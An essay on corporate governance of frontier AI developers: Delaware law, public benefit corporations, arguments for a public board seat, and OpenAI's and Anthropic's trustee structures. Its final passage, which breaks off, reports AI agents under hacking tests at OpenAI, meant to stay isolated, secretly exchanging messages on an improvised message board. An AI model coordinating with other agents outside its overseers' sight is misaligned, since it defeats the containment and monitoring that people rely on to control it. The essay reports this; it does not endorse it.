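# Who Represents the Public's Long-Term Interests in the Governance of Frontier AI Developers

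## How company boards work and who chooses them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems that are among the most capable of the day. When it releases a model, or decides how long to test one before release, it affects people who neither own shares in it nor work for it, including people not yet born. Those people have no vote in the company. Should someone in its governance represent their long-term interests, and who could fill that role?

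Who represents the public depends on ordinary company law, most of it far older than AI. A company's board appoints and removes the chief executive and approves major decisions. The people who sit on it are directors. A member is anyone the firm's rules entitle to help choose the board, which means shareholders and, where the law or the firm lets them elect directors, workers. Everyone else the firm affects is a non-member. Non-members can have an interest in the firm's decisions (what they stand to gain or lose from them) and an interest in its assets (a claim on its equity, models or profits), and someone may have a large interest of one kind and none of the other. A public seat is a board seat whose holder's job is to act for non-members' long-term interests.

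Anthropic and Meta are both Delaware corporations, so the law of that US state is the natural place to begin.

### What a board decides

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. According to *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's corporate law website, the board's work includes setting long-term plans and strategy and hiring and firing executives. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a similar role at venture-backed startups, where boards also approve budgets, pay and stock options and weigh in on whether to sell the company.

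Boards act by majority. Under Delaware's default rules, more than half of the directors must attend, and more than half of those present must agree. On a board of nine, five can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. A single sympathetic director is therefore easy to outvote, though a charter can give one director more votes than the rest. It can also give some of the board's powers to a person or body outside the board, or require a named party's consent for certain decisions, known as reserved matters.

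A board's legal power also has practical limits. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to resign, according to Fan and Nguyen, and Altman was chief executive again within a week.

### Elections, removals and share classes

Stockholders normally elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share. The default in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Anyone with 51 percent of the votes can fill every seat up for election. A charter may limit this control by allowing cumulative voting, which gives stockholders one vote per share for each open seat and lets them put all their votes on one candidate. With five seats open, a block holding just over a sixth of the votes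 can then be sure of filling one.

The holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. One exception is a staggered board, on which only some of the seats come up for election each year. Stockholders need cause to remove a director from such a board before the term ends, unless the charter provides otherwise. Another exception, which matters more for a public seat, applies when the charter lets a separate class of shares elect a director. Only that class can then remove the director without cause. If a seat falls vacant between elections, the remaining directors usually choose the replacement, so a board can select some of its own members without a stockholder vote.

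A share combines a vote, a claim on dividends and a claim on whatever remains if the company dissolves. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a charter separate these rights. One class of shares may carry full votes, another limited votes and another none, with financial rights set separately for each class. Meta's publicly traded shares carry one vote each and its insiders' shares carry ten. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, recorded that Mark Zuckerberg held majority control with 13.6 percent of the equity.

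Votes can also go to people who own little or none of the company. Stockholders can place their shares in a voting trust, where a trustee casts the votes. A charter can let bondholders vote, although they own no stock. It can also make a class's voting power depend on an outside event, including a decision by an outside body, as long as it spells out how. For example, a developer could create shares that elect a director only once an independent evaluator has found that a model crosses a stated threshold of danger. Delaware law therefore permits a board seat whose electors own next to nothing, but the people who already control the company have to agree to create it.

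### To whom directors owe their duties

Directors do not have to follow the orders of whoever chose them. Every director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's best interests rather than one's own, and care means making decisions on adequate information. Courts enforce both duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly, provided most of them had no conflict of interest. Courts usually intervene over a failure of care only if it amounts to gross negligence.

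Investors often negotiate the right to name a director. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists venture capital, private equity and strategic investors among those who receive this right, and notes that they often name one of their own partners, officers or employees. Under Delaware law, these directors owe their duties to the company and to its stockholders as a whole, and a director who favours the appointing group at the others' expense breaches the duty of loyalty. Preferred stockholders of Footprint International Holdco argued that the director they had appointed was bound to vote against deals that harmed them. Judge J. Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery replied in April 2026 that "Delaware law does not generally recognize constituency directors" (quoted in Jenkins, *Fiduciary Duties*, 2026).

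The duty also does not extend to the wider world. In the Meta case, the stockholder James McRitchie argued that most of Meta's investors hold shares across the whole economy, so its directors should avoid profits that damage it. He pointed to reported harms to teenage users, among other things. Laster dismissed the claim. Directors serve their own firm's stockholders as investors in that firm, and the law usually addresses harm to outsiders through measures such as regulation and taxes. Laster added that a company's planners could use its charter to tailor directors' duties toward diversified investors.

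This is a serious obstacle for a public seat on an ordinary corporation's board, because the director holding it could not openly sacrifice stockholders' interests for the sake of future people. The director could still argue that a risky release should be delayed because a disaster would ruin the company, and the business judgment rule would protect a board that agreed. That argument would work in many cases, but not when the public's interest conflicts with the company's, which is when a public seat would be most needed.

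Other common-law countries give directors somewhat more discretion. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI, finds that statutes range from strict shareholder primacy to wider recognition of other groups.

 Even under the more generous statutes, the study finds, employees have very few ways to enforce the duty themselves.

### The public benefit corporation

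Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) seems made for this problem. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

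Directors must therefore consider the interests of non-members, but non-members cannot enforce this requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the balancing requirement creates no duty to people based on their interest in the public benefit or the effects of the company's conduct on them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the requirement, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent.

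In an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion with a single class of shares, shareholders need a 2 percent stake, worth $10 billion, to sue on the public's behalf. Once the company lists, a $2 million stake is enough. A charity or a group of small investors could hold a stake that size, so listing would make such a suit more feasible, though only for people who had bought shares and met the other conditions for suing in the company's name.

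Directors would still have a generous safe harbor. A director satisfies the balancing duty by making a decision that is informed, free of personal interest, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not breached the duty of loyalty. This matters because a charter can shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

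When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best value for stockholders, a rule that lawyers call the *Revlon* duty. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery held that this rule does not bind a PBC's directors (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It had approved a conversion of debt into shares that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the board committee should have pursued alternatives worth more to them. The court suggested that a modified, stricter form of review might apply to such deals, but according to the law firm Reed Smith, it dismissed the case under the safe harbor without settling what that review would involve.

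The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could therefore turn down the highest bidder because it thought the buyer was reckless. The same freedom would protect a board that accepted a worse offer for less public-spirited reasons, as long as it was informed and had no conflict of interest. Directors of a PBC may side with the public, but nobody outside the company can make them do so.

### What counts as a seat, and how to judge one

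Proposals to give the public a voice in AI companies often fail to distinguish between roles with very different powers. A director votes, sees the board's papers and owes fiduciary duties. An observer usually attends meetings and receives papers under a contract, but has no vote and generally owes no fiduciary duty. The contract often lets the company exclude the observer from sensitive discussions. An advisory council offers opinions from outside the board. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, but it does not require directors to seek advice or follow it.

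An outside regulator gets its power from legislation and can bind the company against the board's wishes. Directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company complies, but the regulator has no vote on strategy or on who runs the firm. A board committee in Delaware consists entirely of directors. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. Such a committee could give safety more of the board's attention, but it would not by itself bring in anyone the existing electors had not chosen.

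For any seat, then, four questions matter:

- Who appoints its holder?
- To whom does the holder's duty run?
- What powers go with the seat?
- Who can remove the holder?

The last question has to include abolishing the seat itself, as happened at Footprint. The Class A holders had their own director, one of ten on the board when it approved a new financing in 2023. According to their complaint, he voted for the transactions that put them nearly last in the order of repayment. The company's own figures showed that, at a valuation of $1.2 billion, they would recover 4 percent of their investment while everyone else would recover theirs in full. A new version of the company's governance agreement then eliminated the Class A seat. In the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, Laster refused to read into the earlier agreement a promise that the board would always have a Class A director. The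 Class A holders had money at stake and a negotiated contract. A seat for people with neither would need stronger protection, ideally in a charter that the company could not amend without the consent of whoever fills the seat.

Among leading developers, Anthropic has the clearest example of a board seat filled by someone other than investors, founders or the board itself. In October 2023, its outside counsel, Morley and colleagues, described a design in which trustees with only a tiny financial claim on the company elect one of its five directors, rising in stages to three. The company chose the first trustees, however. OpenAI, which pairs a nonprofit with a for-profit company, is harder to classify because the answer depends on who chooses the nonprofit's own board. Under the share structure that the court described in 2024, Zuckerberg had enough votes to decide the election of Meta's directors.

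## The argument for giving non-members a seat

Anyone who wants a board seat for outsiders has to persuade either the people who control the company or a legislature. The argument they need has five premises:

1. The firm's decisions have lasting effects on non-members.
2. Members gain by giving those effects too little weight.
3. Law, taxes, contracts and markets leave part of the problem unsolved.
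4. Someone inside the boardroom can solve some of what remains.
5. The benefit of having that person there exceeds the cost.

The argument requires all five premises to hold. For instance, if a tax already makes a chemical company pay in full for its pollution, its neighbours may not need a director on its board, even if the pollution has lasting effects on them. Economists and lawyers have written a lot that is relevant to the first three premises. Whether the last two hold depends on how seats for non-members have worked in practice.

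### Lasting effects on different people

A frontier developer's decisions have lasting effects. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot get them back from everyone who has copied them. One that keeps the weights and sells access can withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. Effects on jobs are harder to predict. Anthropic's chief executive has said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear within five years, a forecast that *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* repeats. He may be wrong about the scale, but a much smaller loss would still permanently change many careers.

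But non-members do not all want the same thing. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that can handle most customer-service calls. Its users want the model soon and at a low price. Call-centre workers who would lose their jobs want a delay, or money for retraining. Most of these workers are employed by other companies, whose boards will decide whether to replace them, so the developer controls only part of what happens to them.

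People abroad may be users or displaced workers too, but they can't vote for the government that regulates the developer. Some would lose their work to the model, while others, with few doctors or teachers nearby, might gain more from cheap access than anyone in the developer's own country. Future people would benefit if the technology brought medical advances sooner, but they would also lose the most from an irreversible disaster. They might therefore accept years of delay for a small reduction in that risk, while a patient waiting for treatment today might not.

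A director charged with acting for "the public" would have to choose among these people. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, criticise proposals that ask corporate leaders to serve all stakeholders, meaning everyone with a stake in the company other than its shareholders. They find that advocates of such proposals usually let the leaders decide who counts as a stakeholder and how to settle conflicts between groups. A public seat is open to the same criticism unless the charter specifies whose interests come first. Limiting the job to long-term interests helps a little, because the director should then give less weight to a user's wish for a cheaper product this year. The director would still have to decide how much a 55-year-old's lost career should count against the welfare of people born in 2060.

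### Why members give outsiders too little weight

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, offer a simple model of the conflict between a company's owners and everyone else. A company can take a clean action, which earns a profit of π_clean and harms nobody, or a dirty one, which earns π_dirty and does damage d to outsiders. The two sides conflict when

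π_dirty > π_clean > π_dirty − d.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million and do $50 million of damage by releasing a model now, but would earn $80 million and do no damage by releasing it after six more months of testing. Waiting is better overall, with a net benefit of $80 million rather than $50 million. A board that maximises profit would still release the model now, because the company's owners would earn $20 million more and other people would bear the damage.

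Hart and Zingales allow for shareholders who care about other people. In their model, a shareholder who feels responsible for a decision gives the damage some weight λ, between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean action if π_clean > π_dirty − λd. In this example, that requires a λ above 0.4, so even someone who treats a stranger's loss of a dollar as a loss of 30 cents would vote to release early. The model also assumes that people will pay full price for shares in a dirty company when somebody else made the decision, so the damage does not lower the share price.

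Damage that arrives late counts for even less. To compare a future sum with money today, investors divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years. A harm of $100 billion in 40 years is worth about $2.2 billion today at a rate of 10 percent and about $45 billion at 2 percent. Investors in a risky company might well expect 10 percent, while economists often recommend closer to 2 percent for public decisions with distant effects. A $10 billion precaution that is certain to prevent the harm therefore costs more than it saves at 10 percent, but much less than it saves at 2 percent. This calculation applies only if the company expects to pay for the harm itself. If outsiders will bear it, the company's accounts leave it out, whatever the discount rate.

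The higher rate is defensible if $2.2 billion can earn 10 percent a year, because the money will then grow to $100 billion in 40 years, enough to compensate the victims in full. But someone has to set the money aside, leave it alone for that long and then pay the right people, and no developer has a general duty to do this. Money also cannot make up for every harm.

Executives' pay also gives them reason to favor shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita report that at the 500 largest US companies in 2017, more than 60 percent of the average chief executive's pay came in stock and stock options. They also examined 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association that in 2019 committed its members to serving all stakeholders. On average, 91 percent of these executives' pay depended on performance, and only three of the companies tied a bonus to a measured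 result for stakeholders. At one of the three, Marriott, employee satisfaction accounted for 1 percent of the chief executive's total pay and guest satisfaction for 2 percent.

Better evidence comes from what directors did when the law left them free to choose. A majority of US states adopted constituency statutes in the 1980s and 1990s, which let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and others when someone wants to buy the company. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel reviewed the sizeable private equity buyouts of public companies under these statutes from 2000 through 2019. The companies' leaders negotiated large premiums for shareholders and often extra payments for themselves, but they almost never restricted the buyer's freedom to fire employees. A few buyers promised to keep a headquarters where it was or continue some local giving, but the promises were vague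 and the people they were meant to help could not enforce them.

A buyout is an especially hard case because shareholders can see exactly how much money they would give up. Founders who still run their company and care about its mission may behave better when deciding how long to test a model. But the directors of a public benefit corporation have much the same freedom as these directors had, and outsiders have just as little power to make them use it.

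### What laws and markets leave undone

None of this would justify a board seat if other institutions already protected outsiders. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that they generally do, or can. They think managers should be directly accountable to shareholders alone because this best serves society as a whole, not because shareholders matter more than other people. Everyone else, in their view, is better off relying on contracts and regulation. Workers have labour, pension and safety law. Consumers have product liability, antitrust law and rules on disclosure. The wider public has environmental law and the right to sue over mass harms.

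How well this works for an AI developer depends on which non-members are involved. Users do fairly well because they have a contract and can often switch to a competitor, although they may not be able to detect a dangerous flaw. Displaced workers do worse because employment law governs their relationship with their employer, not with the company that built the model. Their protection against the employer is also limited. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that replacing a worker with an AI tool does not by itself make the dismissal unfair if the selection process was fair.

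Victims of a catastrophe could sue if they survived and could trace the harm to the developer, but they might collect very little. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a developer with $50 billion in assets that caused $500 billion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, apart from any insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that limited liability creates special problems for creditors, and that company law should deal with some of them directly. The victims would also be creditors, although they never agreed to lend the company anything. But this does not quite justify giving them a seat, because outside bankruptcy, the protections that Hansmann and Kraakman have in mind are rules such as limits on dividends, which give creditors no part in running the company.

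People abroad have to rely on a foreign government, or on their own government's ability to enforce its rules against a foreign company. Future people cannot sign a contract, sue or vote.

Hart and Zingales give further reasons to doubt that governments will deal with every harm. The political process is often inefficient, courts block some laws, and some duties are hard to write into a rule; their example is treating workers with dignity. A requirement to test a model "enough" is similarly hard to define when nobody knows what the model can do until testing is under way. The developer's board can see the test results before the public does, and before regulators do unless the law requires the company to share them.

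So existing law leaves a gap, which is widest for future people and people abroad. But legislators could respond by improving the law, and a regulation would apply to every developer in its jurisdiction, not only to a company with such a board seat. Advocates of a seat therefore have to show that legislators will leave the gap open for some time, or that a director can do something a regulator cannot.

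### Whether outsiders are owed a say

Some political philosophers argue for including outsiders on grounds of fairness, whatever the effect on decisions. One version of the all-affected principle, described in Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), is that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. Warren, in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), traces the principle's appeal to the thought that people without a say in such decisions are subject to forces they can hardly control. He also observes that the principle often conflicts with the usual practice of basing the right to vote on membership in the group. Companies follow this practice when they decide who may vote.

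The principle is hard to limit, because which people a group affects depends on what it decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, reasoned that a consistent version would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading, but adds that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of setting boundaries between groups of voters. The principle also has strange results when applied to companies. A competitor that loses its customers to a better model is affected by the developer's decision, but few people would offer it a seat.

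A narrower version avoids some of this. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. That would include people who could lose their livelihood, but not those who could only lose a favourite chatbot feature. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss another option, a rule that would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. In a company, though, shareholders elect directors to make hundreds of decisions, and the weights would have to change with each one.

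In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö denies that the all-affected principle requires including people several generations away, because in his view we cannot affect them. This sounds odd, but it is related to a well-known puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in 200 years would not have existed had we chosen differently, and it is hard to say that our choice made them worse off. The puzzle has less force over 40 years, since many of the people who will be alive then have already been born. A duty to leave a safe world to whoever comes next also avoids the puzzle, because it does not depend on anyone's identity. But this supports giving a director such a duty rather than giving unborn people a vote.

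Even if the principle is accepted, it is likely to be hard to apply. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who already have the vote tend to resist extending it, since each new voter dilutes the power of the rest. His example is nineteenth-century Britain, where middle-class reformers lost their enthusiasm for further reform after getting the vote. A developer's shareholders have the same reason to refuse to amend the charter.

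Lawyers have a different theory of who deserves consideration, based on what people put into a company. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) begins with two researchers who want to develop a drug together. Each has to invest time and skill that will be worth little if the project fails, and nobody can say afterwards how much each contributed to the result. If they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to slack off. If they wait to divide the gains, they may waste them fighting. Putting one researcher in charge does not solve the problem either, because the other will fear exploitation and invest too little, and the one in charge may sell the project to a third person.

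Drawing on work by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, Blair and Stout propose that both researchers hand control to an outsider who has made no such investment. They argue that the board of directors plays this part in a public corporation. The corporation owns the assets, and the board divides the gains among everyone who has made an investment specific to the company. This can include employees who learn skills of little use elsewhere, or a town that builds roads and schools to serve the firm.

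*Team Production Revisited* (2021) finds that the theory still describes American corporations despite two decades of growing shareholder power. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) is more critical of the theory's account of the standard boards should use to make decisions.

Blair and Stout's theory supports a public seat less than it first seems to. It supports a board that does not simply obey shareholders, and it gives employees a serious claim to the board's attention. But Blair and Stout conclude that neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should directly control directors, which is a reason not to fill seats with representatives of particular groups. The theory also concerns people who have invested something in the company, which future people have not done. People whose writing helped to train a model have contributed to it, but they can usually still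 sell or use that writing elsewhere, so they do not depend on the company in the way that the researchers Blair and Stout describe depend on each other.

### Friedman's objection and the shareholder vote

The economist Milton Friedman thought it illegitimate for a company's managers to pursue the public good at its owners' expense. Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that an executive works for the owners and should generally make them as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and the company's interests justify is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Governments have elections, legislatures and courts to control taxation, and he saw nothing comparable in a company. He also doubted that running a business taught anyone how to solve social problems. He concluded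 that if executives are going to act as civil servants, "then they must be selected through a political process."

That conclusion counts more against a public-spirited director picked by the company than against one picked by the public. Friedman would not have welcomed the second kind either, since he objected to extending politics into every human activity. But he accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a school or a hospital. Investors who buy shares in a company whose charter already includes a public seat have accepted that seat in a similar way, while shareholders on whom a legislature imposes one have not.

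Hart and Zingales answer a different part of the argument, Friedman's view that companies should make money and let stockholders spend it on good causes if they wish. This works when the good cause is separate from the business, as with donations to charity. In the example of the early release, if the damage were only $20 million, delay would cost the owners exactly what it saved everyone else, so they might as well take the profit and give some of it away. But sometimes a company can prevent a harm far more cheaply than anyone can repair it. In Hart and Zingales's example, shareholders who worry about mass killings may achieve more by stopping Walmart from selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating their dividends to gun control. A developer's shareholders are in a similar position, because no dividend would let them recall weights the company had already published.

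Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* points out that a vote would also ease Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because managers could no longer choose the social goals alone. Shareholders would plausibly use such votes. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce a company's market value.

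Shareholder votes would not fully replace a public seat, because outsiders' interests would count only as much as shareholders chose. Votes are also attached to shares, so a controlling shareholder such as Zuckerberg could decide the result alone. And a developer could hardly put a confidential test result to thousands of shareholders each time it decided whether to release a model.

### The claim on a developer's assets

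People who want the public to have a share of AI companies' wealth often confuse the argument for that with the argument for giving the public a say in the companies' decisions. The argument for a say rests on different grounds, four of which are common.

If a company began as a charity, as OpenAI did, the public can have a strong legal claim on it, because money given for a charitable purpose generally has to keep serving one. This argument doesn't apply to a developer that started as a business.

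Another argument, also used for a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders, is that developers train their models on knowledge that humanity built up together. The models would be worth little without that knowledge. But novelists and engineers also draw on common knowledge without using it up, and people don't generally conclude that the public owns part of their work. If a developer has used identifiable people's writing, paying those people is a more exact remedy than giving shares to everyone. And if the knowledge belongs to all of humanity, it is not obvious why one country's treasury should collect the proceeds.

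Governments also paid for much of the research on which AI depends. A private investor would have asked for equity in return. Governments usually did not, and they have already collected taxes on some of the resulting profits and wages. The argument may work better as a reason to set different terms for future grants than as a claim on companies that relied on the existing terms.

Finally, the public is not paid for the risks it bears. Shareholders expect a return for the risk that the company will fail, while people who would suffer from a catastrophic accident receive nothing for the risk of one. This seems the most persuasive of the four arguments, since it applies to every frontier developer and becomes stronger as the danger grows. But it most directly supports reducing the risk or making the company insure against it. Shares are a clumsy form of compensation because they pay best when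 the company does well, even if it does so by taking risks. In the example above, a public fund with a 10 percent stake would receive $2 million of the extra profit from early release, while the public would suffer $50 million of damage. A fund manager whose job was to maximise returns would therefore favour early release, even though the public as a whole would want the company to wait.

The public may be missing less than it seems by not owning shares in AI developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy have kept only a small fraction of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, the public will receive most of the gains through better and cheaper products. However, his estimate is an average from past innovations, and a developer with few competitors might keep more. It also covers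 consumers as a group, so someone who can buy a cheaper service but has lost the job of providing it could still be worse off.

Even if the public has a sound financial claim, that does not entitle it to a vote, because non-voting shares could satisfy the claim in full. Conversely, people who live with the risk of a disaster have good reason to want a say in the company's decisions, whether or not they are owed any of its profits. But a financial stake also gives its holder a reason to want some control, since other people's decisions can wipe out most of its value, as the Class A holders of Footprint discovered. A public shareholder would therefore want some protection against dilution or a cheap sale of the assets, though a right to veto those transactions might be enough.

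### The evidence a seat still needs

Bebchuk and Tallarita make the most detailed challenge to the fourth premise, that someone in the boardroom can make a difference. They expect that letting customers, suppliers, workers and other groups help elect directors would fail. Somebody would have to decide how many seats each group deserved. Customers are scattered and constantly changing, so it is unclear how they could hold an election or who would inform them. Their director might have little reason to stay loyal once elected, because customers have nothing like the share price or the threat of a proxy fight, a contested election in which investors try to replace the board. The majority could also ignore a loyal director. These problems are greater for future people, who cannot even complain.

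These are predictions, and experience could prove them wrong. Evidence for them would be a decision that the board changed, delayed or dropped because of a public or worker director, or a difference in conduct between otherwise similar companies with and without such a director. It would also help to know whether the director saw the important papers in time. Showing that a company has had such a director for many years would not be enough, because the rest of the board may have outvoted that director throughout.

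Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends partly on the discount rate. Suppose a public director reduces the chance of the $100 billion harm in 40 years by one percentage point. That reduction is worth about $450 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent, but only about $22 million at 10 percent. If the director's caution costs the company $200 million in delays, the seat is worth its cost only at the lower rate. Studies of past boards cannot settle which rate is right, but they can show how often public directors cause delay or deadlock, and whether investors put in less money as a result.

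A public seat could harm the people it is meant to represent. A careful developer that waits may lose ground to a careless one. Directors who answer less to shareholders may also use their freedom to protect themselves, and Hansmann and Kraakman believe this is largely why the mid-century American ideal of the public-spirited manager lost its appeal. Bebchuk and Tallarita worry most that promises of better corporate governance will delay laws that would do more good. If they are right, a public seat could do harm even if it changed nothing in how the company is run, by giving legislators a reason not to regulate the company.

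## Trustees and nonprofit boards at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic let people other than investors choose most of their directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Both bodies exist to keep a company working for humanity as well as for its owners.

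### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The charity's directors controlled both. On paper, the board had nearly every feature one would want in a board meant to represent the public. Its directors owed their duty to a mission, they chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, partly over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Employees responded with a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Their departure would have left the board with almost nobody to run the company. After Altman returned, the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers eventually left the company.

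The letter worked because it reduced what the board could gain by holding firm. The directors might have kept control of a company without staff while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to humanity. Even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in. The board had also told the staff very little about its reasons, and might have kept more of their support by explaining itself better. But the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff are ready to leave with that person.

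Some critics have the opposite worry, that nobody can stop a board like this. Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board while owned by Unilever. During a controversy over the brand, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, complained that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them. OpenAI's directors were just as hard for investors to remove, but this did not protect them because the pressure came from the staff.

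### What OpenAI promised in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), arguing that it needed to offer investors ordinary shares to raise enough money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that opposed much of the restructuring, checks OpenAI's conduct against each commitment.

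The restructuring removed a cap on investors' profits. Under a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could never receive more than $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The Foundation instead owns shares worth close to $200 billion, which it can start spending sooner. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about half a percent of its stake. If it were a private foundation, American law would require it to spend 5 percent, or about $10 billion. The critics find the slow pace odd, given that Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have what he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year.

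A stake that large also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to dislike safety delays. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases or helping displaced workers. The directors could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

The agreements deal with this by limiting what the PBC's directors may consider. On most questions, the directors must balance the interests of investors and others, as in any PBC. On safety and security questions, the charter allows them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outperform people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity. On these questions, they must ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's.

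In the earlier example, a company would earn $20 million more by releasing a model before it finished testing, but outsiders would suffer $50 million of damage. The directors of an ordinary PBC could probably defend either choice in court. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the $20 million, so delay should be an easy choice. But they can still weigh other reasons, and they could defend an early release by saying that it served the mission, perhaps because patients would get a useful tool sooner or because a less careful rival was about to release something similar. OpenAI also has not said which decisions it counts as safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell how often the rule applies.

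The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors through its Class N shares. It can also remove them, although *Not For Private Gain* describes only the power to appoint as exclusive. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. All but one of them also sit on the PBC's board, so in practice OpenAI's boards choose their own members.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, is the only director who sits solely on the Foundation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second such director. By September it had not named one, but had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

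The overlap gives directors access to the company's papers and an understanding of its business, whereas a separate charity board might depend on what executives chose to tell it. However, the Foundation's most important job is to check the PBC, and nearly all of its directors share responsibility for the decisions they review. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their two sets of duties, but this is a modest safeguard given the size of the conflict.

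The Foundation is better protected against losing its position. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell or merge material assets, create new shares that vote for directors, or amend the charter to the Foundation's disadvantage. The Class A holders of Footprint lost their director because they had no such veto. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and the critics want it to confirm that the Foundation will keep these powers afterward.

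### What the safety committee has done

The Safety and Security Committee oversees how the PBC develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to take precautions, including stopping a release. The agreements also called for a contract giving the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that many other times its requests for more information before its final review had also caused a delay. He reported no pushback from the company.

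So people with a duty to the public did affect when a developer released its models, which we would not expect from Bebchuk and Tallarita's predictions. It is harder to say how much influence they had. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why. A month's delay over the executives' objections would show far more influence than a week spent finishing a test that the company already wanted to finish. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things the company was happy to give.

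OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 happened well before any release. The company was testing the hacking ability of models with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It meant to keep about 1,200 of these agents isolated from one another. Not For Private Gain pieces together what happened from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and an outside investigation:

- From May 12, agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI employees noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.
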